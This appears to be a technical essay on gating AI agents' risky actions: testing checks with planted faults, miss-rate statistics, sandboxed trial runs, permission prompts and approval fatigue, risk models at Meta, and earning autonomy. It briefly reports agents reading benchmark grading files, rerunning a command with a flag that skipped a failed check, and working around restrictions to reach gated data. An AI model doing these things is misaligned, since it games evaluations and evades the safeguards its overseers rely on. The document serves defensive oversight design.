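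A check that passes these tests once may later stop working without an error, for example because somebody changed a permission or renamed a table. To catch this, a scheduled job can propose an action the check should refuse, such as deleting every row of a dummy table that carries a production label. The job can do this once a day through the live harness and alert somebody if the check doesn't refuse. The table must be disposable, because its rows may be deleted if the check fails. A test like this might have exposed the bug in Facebook's audit tool, depending on which commands the bug affected.

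If a model is part of the check, its answer may differ from one run to the next, so every run should count separately. *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows* (2026) runs each test several times and uses the majority result, which would hide some of the check's misses. For example, a check that stops a harmful deletion in three runs out of five would count as a success, but in practice it would let the deletion through 40% of the time.

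The log should also record which model answered, because a new version needs its own test. In Yang's study, the provider answered 50 of one judge's 112 batches with a different version from the one requested, usually without any other sign of the change.

The agent shouldn't be able to read the planted faults. Gao and colleagues reviewed 16,511 commands from InfraBench and kept 27 warnings, 22 of which were about agents looking for the benchmark's grading material. One agent ran the grading script and read the files that held its scores.

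### How many planted faults a claim needs

If a check catches all 60 planted faults, the exact version of the 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound of 4.9% on its miss rate, with 95% confidence. If it misses one of the 60, the bound rises to 7.7%. The table shows how many faults a team must plant to support a claim about the miss rate at the same confidence level.

| Claim about the miss rate | Faults needed with no misses | Faults needed with one miss |
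|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 29 | 46 |
| Below 5% | 59 | 93 |
| Below 1% | 299 | 473 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

Confirming that three checks jointly miss less than 0.8% of faults takes 373 faults, with none missed by all three. A program that writes variations automatically can feasibly produce that many. Confirming a much lower rate would take too many faults to be feasible, and Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments also can't justify assuming failures are independent at such low rates.

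The faults also have to be different from one another. Sixty deletions on the wrong server, each naming a different table, are close to a single test. If the results within a group of *n* similar tests have a correlation of ρ, the group is worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent tests. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) measured this for a program that marks a small model's answers. The correlation between its errors on eight answers to the same question was 0.53, so the eight were worth only 1.7 independent tests. If a team planted six kinds of fault with ten variants of each, and the correlation was equally strong, its 60 faults would be worth about ten. Catching all of them would support a miss rate below about 25%, not 5%.

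### Why planted faults may be easier than real ones

The calculation assumes that the planted faults are a random sample of the harmful actions the agent will propose. They almost never are, because people plant the faults they can think of, and they have usually written checks for those already. Knight and Leveson suggest that ordinary tests have a similar problem, because the people who write them tend to have the same blind spots as the programmers. They cite a study of eight programs in which extensive tests were unlikely to find the faults that made programs fail together.

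In Yang's figures, the patterns had a miss rate of about 6% on two collections of cases and 52.9% on cloud services. One of the two collections had been used to tune the patterns. In the other, whenever a case exposed a missing pattern, the developers added the pattern and kept the case. A team that tested only on those collections would have greatly underestimated the miss rate on cloud services. *Anomaly Detection and Root Cause Analysis for Microservice Systems* (2026) similarly reports that when programs look for the causes of failures, their results on synthetic data often don't carry over to real systems.

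The best remedy is to have someone who hasn't read the check plant the faults. That person can work from incident reports that the check's author hasn't used. The faults should include all four causes of misses, since it is tempting to plant 60 wrong identifiers and no slow or cumulative harm. Replayed incidents need a separate count, because a check written after an incident will naturally catch it.

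Real misses and near misses are the only direct evidence of how realistic the planted faults are. After each one, the team should look for a similar planted fault before repairing the check. If there is none, the measured miss rate didn't cover that kind of action, and the team should add the new fault to the set along with several others of its kind.

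## Deciding what the agent may do after each result

Once a team knows roughly how often a check is wrong, it can decide what the agent may do after each result. A check can pass, fail or return "unknown", which means that it couldn't establish whether the fact was true. The gate then has five possible responses:

- Let the agent proceed.
- Have it do less, for instance change 100 prices instead of 50,000.
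- Make the action reversible first, for instance by taking a snapshot.
- Ask a person.
- Stop. The harness doesn't run the action, and it tells the agent why.

| Severity | Example | Pass | Unknown | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to undo | Edit a file under version control | Proceed | Proceed and log the doubt | Stop, and let the agent correct the edit |
| Slow to undo | Change 50,000 prices | Proceed | Do less: change 100 prices and look at them | Stop |
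| Very hard to undo | Delete 1,200 inactive accounts | Proceed | Make it reversible first: hide the accounts for 30 days | Stop |
| Impossible to undo | Send a large payment | Ask a person | Stop until somebody has verified the fact | Stop |

The failure of an inexact test, such as a guessed limit on the number of rows, belongs in the "unknown" column because it suggests a problem without proving one.

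If several checks cover one action, the gate should act on the worst result. For example, one failed check showing that the agent is on the wrong server outweighs ten passed checks on backups and permissions.

```python
ORDER = ["pass", "unknown", "fail"]
def respond(severity, results):
    return TABLE[severity][max(results or ["unknown"], key=ORDER.index)]
```

`TABLE` holds the responses above. An action with no results counts as unknown, so a check that somebody forgot to connect isn't treated as a pass.

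### Running the command where it can be undone

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Caper that makes shell commands reversible before it judges them. Caper takes a snapshot of the container, the sealed-off environment in which the agent works. It then runs the command in the container with the network switched off and records which files changed, which secrets the command read and which connections it tried to open. A second model compares a short report of these effects with the user's request. If the model approves the command, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why the command was rejected.

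In one task the user asked for `make migrate`, which also dropped three tables. Nothing in the command showed this, but the report showed the database file shrinking from 32 KB to 20 KB, and the second model blocked the command. The agent then backed up the database and ran only the migration script.

On 682 tasks from Hu and colleagues' SABER benchmark, 6.7% of runs with Caper ended in harm, compared with 19.7% without any approval and at least 14.8% with each of six other systems. Wu and colleagues also built 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking tool destroys a file, each paired with a "safe twin" whose tool is harmless. The same second model was the judge in every row below.

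| What the second model saw | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus effects predicted from the files | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus effects observed in the snapshot | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Predicting a command's result prevented slightly more harm than observing it in a trial run, but prediction left so much uncertainty that the model also blocked most harmless commands. The main benefit of a trial run is therefore fewer false alarms.

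The judge also has to be separate from the agent. Another system, YoloFS, showed the agent its own file changes and let it undo them. The agent undid something in 66 of the 102 dangerous tasks. It undid nothing in the other 36, and 33 of those ended in harm.

Caper can't undo an email or a write to a remote database, so it can't fully test a command meant to reach another system. A tool that waits a day before deleting anything would pass as well. For changes within one database, the transaction around the guarded deletion serves the same purpose as the snapshot.

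### When the check has no answer

The harness should treat an unknown result as a fail when letting the action through would cost more, on average, than holding it. In the earlier cost example, one action in 200 was wrong and holding a sound action cost $5. Without a check, an action that could lose *L* would lose 0.005*L* on average, which exceeds $5 once *L* is above about $1,000. So when the result is unknown, the harness should hold a deletion that could lose $50,000 and let through an edit that could lose $20.

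That threshold is probably too high, because unknown results and mistakes often have the same cause. A lookup may return nothing because the agent invented the identifier.

A strict rule stops work when the checker is down. Suppose the agent takes 10,000 consequential actions a month, or about 14 an hour, and the checker fails for four hours. The harness holds 56 actions, which costs $280. If a wrong action loses $50,000, each check saves $200 on average, so letting all 56 through unchecked would cost about $11,200. If a wrong action loses only $100, each check saves 40 cents on average, so letting them through would cost about $22, which is less than the cost of holding them.

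If the agent is trying to repair the outage that took down the checker, holding the repair could do far more harm than holding a routine action. In that case, the team needs its emergency bypass and rehearsed rollback.

If a check returns invalid data, the harness should also treat the result as unknown. During the October 2025 outage, AWS customers couldn't open support cases for almost three hours. The support site got account data from another program, and AWS had designed the site to skip this program if it didn't respond. Instead, the program returned invalid data, and the site blocked legitimate customers. Skipping a failed check was the right design there, since wrongly refusing help during an outage does more harm than wrongly showing a support form.

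If a read-only probe times out, the harness can safely run it two or three more times, because the probe returned no result on whether the action should go ahead. That reason doesn't apply to repeating a check that has already failed, because that check did return a result.

### What a pass and a failure are worth

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 0.5% are wrong. The check catches 80% of the wrong ones and stops 2% of the correct ones.

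| | Check passes | Check fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong actions | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Sound actions | 9,751 | 199 | 9,950 |
| Total | 9,761 | 239 | 10,000 |

Of 239 alarms, 40 (17%) are correct. The agent therefore shouldn't treat a failed check as proof that something is broken, and above all it shouldn't start repairing whatever the check flagged.

A pass lowers the risk of a wrong action from 0.5% to 0.1%. If a wrong action loses $50,000, the expected loss after a pass is still about $51 per action. In the last row of the response table, the agent therefore asks a person even after a pass, though this helps only if the person reads the request.

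### Retrying until the check passes

If a check misses a share *m* of wrong actions and its errors are independent from one try to the next, a wrong action gets through within *k* tries with probability

$$1 - (1 - m)^k$$

| Tries allowed | Wrong action gets through | Sound action never gets through |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2% |
| 2 | 36% | 0.04% |
| 3 | 49% | 0.0008% |
| 5 | 67% | Almost never |
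| 10 | 89% | Almost never |

In the example with 10,000 actions, allowing one retry would lose far more money than it saves. It would let through eight more wrong actions, which at $50,000 each would cost $400,000. Retries do reduce false alarms, as the last column shows, but cutting them from 199 to about four would save only about $975.

The table applies to checks with some randomness, such as a model judge, but not to repeated exact lookups. It also applies to agents that change the proposal after each refusal, even if the change is tiny. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* mentions an agent whose deployment failed a preliminary check. The agent then reran the command with a flag that skipped the check.

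Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) includes cases in which Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping, for example to reach data behind a token or a fee. Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct would require a model to fail the task rather than work around the rules. The draft is meant to guide models from 2027, according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026). A model trained on such a rule may still break it, so the harness also has to limit retries.

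Claude Code's automatic mode returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If nobody is there to approve, it ends the session. Three tries are reasonable for ordinary commands, because most blocked agents find a safer route, but they are too many for an irreversible action. Anthropic measured a miss rate of 17% for an early version. At that rate, a wrong action would get through within three independent tries 43% of the time.

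After a proposed irreversible action fails a check, the agent should get another try only if the facts have changed, for instance because it has removed incorrect identifiers from its list. The harness should identify repeated attempts by what they would affect, so deleting the same table through a Python script counts as a second try even though the command is different.

### Asking a person

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), up from 93% in Anthropic's earlier article. This doesn't prove that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5% of actions if only one in 200 were wrong.

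The same article describes a more informative experiment, in which Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers for what the testers believed was a coding study. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one permission request.

| | Dangerous commands stopped |
|---|---|
| Testers | 143 of 1,053 (13.6%) |
| Automatic mode | 937 of 1,053 (89.0%) |
| Testers, among the 116 that automatic mode allowed | 6 (5.2%) |

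The testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, a decline called *approval fatigue*. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so a person guarding a real database would probably do better. Anthropic also sells the product that won the comparison. But the gap is too large for these objections to reverse the result.

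If the check in the 10,000-action example sent all 239 alarms to people as inattentive as these testers, they would stop about five of the 40 wrong actions and approve the other 35. Asking them about actions that pass the check would help even less. The expected loss after a pass was $51 per action, so a reviewer who catches 5% of mistakes would save about $2.60 per action, less than the $5 cost of asking.

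Many users have stopped reading permission requests. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users have either started a session this way or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

Automatic mode replaces most of these questions with a model that reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so those can't influence its decision. A quick first stage flags anything doubtful, and a slower second stage reconsiders only those actions. In the early version, the first stage alone stopped 8.5% of sound actions, and the two stages together stopped 0.4%. If 50 of every 10,000 actions were wrong, adding the second stage would raise the share of stopped actions that were wrong from about 5% to 51%.

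The second stage also let more dangerous actions through. The full system missed 17% of them, but this comes from only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the model took this as consent to overwrite the project's shared history. An approval should therefore name the exact action and its target.

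*Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026), an independent test, used deliberately ambiguous requests and found a miss rate well above 17%, largely because automatic mode didn't check file edits inside the project. Anthropic has since strengthened the system, and the 89% is the newest figure for commands. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because obviously dangerous commands are easier to catch than the plausible ones an overeager agent runs.

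Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, even though people missed 86% of dangerous commands in an experiment. Reviewing one important change a day is a different task from approving the fiftieth request in an hour. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code shows them, compared with 3% of individual requests. A team should therefore ask for approval rarely and show the reviewer what will change. "Delete 1,187 accounts, none with an order since 2024" is easier to judge than a SQL statement. The team can also measure how often its reviewers miss dangerous requests by occasionally inserting one that the harness will never run.

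### Choosing between execute, ask and refuse

To ask only a few questions, an agent needs some way to choose them. *Safety Sentry* (Chen, Hu and Wang, 2026) trains a small model to sort each proposed action into one of three groups. It executes actions that are clearly safe, refuses those that would be unacceptable whatever the user wanted, and asks when the action might be fine but the user's intention or the target is unclear.

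The researchers collected actions from agents working on nine real programs, including a password manager, a medical records system and an email server, all filled with invented data. They added cases from existing benchmarks. Two language models labelled each action, and the researchers settled the models' disagreements and checked the whole test set.

The trained model gives a probability to each choice. It refuses if "refuse" is the most likely. Otherwise it executes only if

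$$\frac{p_{\text{execute}}}{p_{\text{execute}} + p_{\text{ask}}} \ge \tau$$

and asks if not. A team can raise the threshold τ to get more questions and fewer unauthorised actions, but no setting turns a refusal into permission. The value that best balanced the two errors was 0.78 for the password manager and 0.38 for a system that tracks customer support requests.

| Model and test | Correct choices | Asked when it should have executed | Executed when it should have asked |
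|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Sentry, familiar programs | 91.0% | 5.1% | 5.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, same test | 72.7% | 13.5% | 14.8% |
| Safety Sentry, unfamiliar email server | 85.4% | 16.5% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, same test | 80.8% | 11.5% | 20.5% |

Safety Sentry was trained on labels made in the same way as the test labels, while Claude had only a prompt, so Safety Sentry's large lead on familiar programs is partly due to having learned the labellers' conventions. Results on the email server are a better guide to performance in a new deployment. Safety Sentry led by less than five percentage points there, and it asked more needless questions than Claude but acted without permission much less often.

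About a third of the test actions needed a question, but the share is probably far smaller in ordinary work. If it were 1%, Safety Sentry would ask at most 95 necessary questions and about 500 needless ones in 10,000 actions. The model can also use only the text it is given, so lookups should settle as many facts as possible before it decides whether to ask.

### Risk scores for code changes at Meta

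Meta has used a similar idea for years on changes to its code. Many companies declare a *code freeze* during busy periods, when they allow only urgent changes. This blocks far more changes than necessary. At Amazon's Prime Video, for example, freezes block every change, although only about 5% of changes have historically caused incidents, according to *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026).

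*Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale* (Mockus, Abreu and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta replaced full code freezes with a model that predicts which changes will cause an outage. The model uses factors such as the outage history of the files, the number of files changed and the number of reviewers. Low-risk changes go ahead. Anyone submitting a risky change has to justify it in writing, and sometimes an expert has to approve it.

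On past data, lists of sensitive files chosen by experts would have stopped 27.3% of changes and caught 38% of those that caused outages. The model would have caught 60.8% while stopping the same number of changes. The changes it would have stopped were about four times as likely to cause an outage as the rest. Its score is good enough for deciding which changes need a closer look, but not for rejecting a change outright.

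During one winter freeze, the model stopped 16% of changes, and engineers got more than a third of these through by giving a reason. Compared with the previous winter, Meta released 42% more changes and had 52% fewer outages. Other things may have improved between the two winters, so the model may not account for the whole difference. Meta also reports that during a sensitive period in 2024 it released over 10,000 changes that a freeze would once have blocked, with minimal effect on production.

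Requiring a written reason probably works less well for agents than for people, because an agent can quickly justify any action. The gate should instead require evidence that a program can check, such as a passed rehearsal or a recent restore test.

### When the response does the damage

An automatic response to a failed check can do more harm than the fault it was meant to contain. AWS's load balancers, which spread traffic over many machines, stop sending traffic to machines that fail health checks. On 20 October 2025, a few hours after the DNS failure that cut off DynamoDB, the load balancers began cutting off healthy machines because of these checks.

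AWS was still working through a backlog of network settings for newly started machines. The health-check system put new machines into service before their settings had arrived, so some checks failed even though the equipment was fine. The results switched between failing and passing, so machines kept leaving and rejoining the service. This overloaded the health-check system, and the resulting delays triggered an automatic failover that took more capacity out of service. Some applications no longer had enough machines to handle their traffic.

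AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 am. At 9:36 am engineers switched off the automatic failover, which brought the healthy machines back and ended the connection errors. AWS has since said it is adding a limit on how much capacity one load balancer can remove when health checks fail.

Such a limit makes sense because unrelated faults rarely happen at once. If one machine in 100 fails its check, it is probably broken, and removing it does little harm. If 40 fail within a minute, they probably share a cause that removing them won't fix, or the check itself is wrong. In either case, removing all 40 would make things worse.

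The same reasoning applies to an agent that responds to failed checks by restarting servers or restoring files, so the harness should cap the number of such repairs per hour. It should also track how often the gate stops actions. In the 10,000-action example, the gate normally stops about 2.4% of them. If that share suddenly rises to 30%, the harness should keep holding irreversible actions and alert a person, who can find out whether the agent or the check has gone wrong.

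### Earning and losing autonomy

Months of work without a mistake are limited evidence that an agent needs fewer interruptions. By the 3/*n* rule, 3,000 actions without an error support only the claim that the error rate is below 0.1% for actions of the same kind, so a team that has seen 3,000 clean file edits still knows almost nothing about how the agent deletes databases.

When one error loses $50,000, even a 0.1% upper bound on the error rate allows an expected loss of up to $50 per action. A check that catches 80% of mistakes could save up to $40 of that for about 11 cents. A clean record is therefore a good reason to ask people less often, but cheap automatic checks are still worth keeping.

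The record is also reliable only if somebody has verified the results, because a silent failure looks like a success. Wrong actions that the gate stopped must count as errors. Otherwise, the record measures the agent and the gate together and gives little information about the agent alone. The count should restart when someone changes the model or rewrites the prompt.

A user's past approvals are a particularly weak basis for trust. *Hedwig* (2026) describes a coding agent that learns from a user's past decisions how often to ask. In its test, the agent skipped some questions about low-risk plans when a simulated user approved 95% of requests. The average Claude Code user approves more than that, at 97%, possibly just by clicking without reading. Hedwig limits the danger by stopping for certain risks, such as changes to security-sensitive files, whatever the user's habits.

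Meta bases autonomy on what happened after each change. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, describe RADAR, a system that releases some code changes without human review. Many of these come from AI agents following runbooks, which are saved instructions for one kind of job, such as removing unused code. Each runbook has to qualify separately:

- Over the past 60 days, its changes must have caused no production incidents, and people must have reversed or rejected few of them.
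- It must have released a minimum number of changes, so that the record means something.
- A daily cap limits how many it can release. The cap starts low and can rise to 2,000 for runbooks with a good record.
- A proven runbook may release changes from the safer half by predicted risk. Others are limited to the safest fifth.
- Meta permanently bars some runbooks that have caused incidents or that deal with sensitive code.

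Approved changes also wait for a set time before release, so that a person can still reject them.

RADAR has reviewed over 535,000 changes and released more than 331,000. The reviewed changes caused production incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes, and people reversed them a third as often. Since RADAR selects changes that already look safe, these figures mainly show that the selection works. They don't show that automatic review is safer than human review of the same changes. The most useful idea for other teams is to keep a separate record for each kind of job, because in a single score for the whole agent, thousands of easy changes would hide a few dangerous ones.

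Site reliability engineers, who keep large services running, use a related tool called an *error budget*. A service that promises to be available 99.9% of the time has a budget of about 43 minutes of downtime every 30 days. While some of that budget remains, the team can release new features freely. Once it is used up, the team works on reliability instead.

An online shop could give its agent a budget of ten wrong prices a month. After the tenth, the agent would have to ask before changing any price for the rest of the month. This works because wrong prices are common, cost the shop fairly little and are easy to correct. A budget doesn't work for deleting the customer database, since nobody would accept even one such error.

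For irreversible actions, the team can count the wrong actions that the gate caught. If the agent usually proposes 40 wrong actions in 10,000 and this month it proposed 80, it has become less reliable even though no harm has occurred. The team should tighten the agent's limits at once and loosen them only after a new clean record. If an irreversible error gets through, the team should withdraw the agent's permission for that kind of action until somebody has found the cause and added a check for it.

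The agent must not be able to restore its own permissions. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Claude Code ignores automatic mode if it is set in a project's settings files, which an agent working on the project might edit. The harness should likewise keep the response table, the retry counts and the error budget where only a person can change them.
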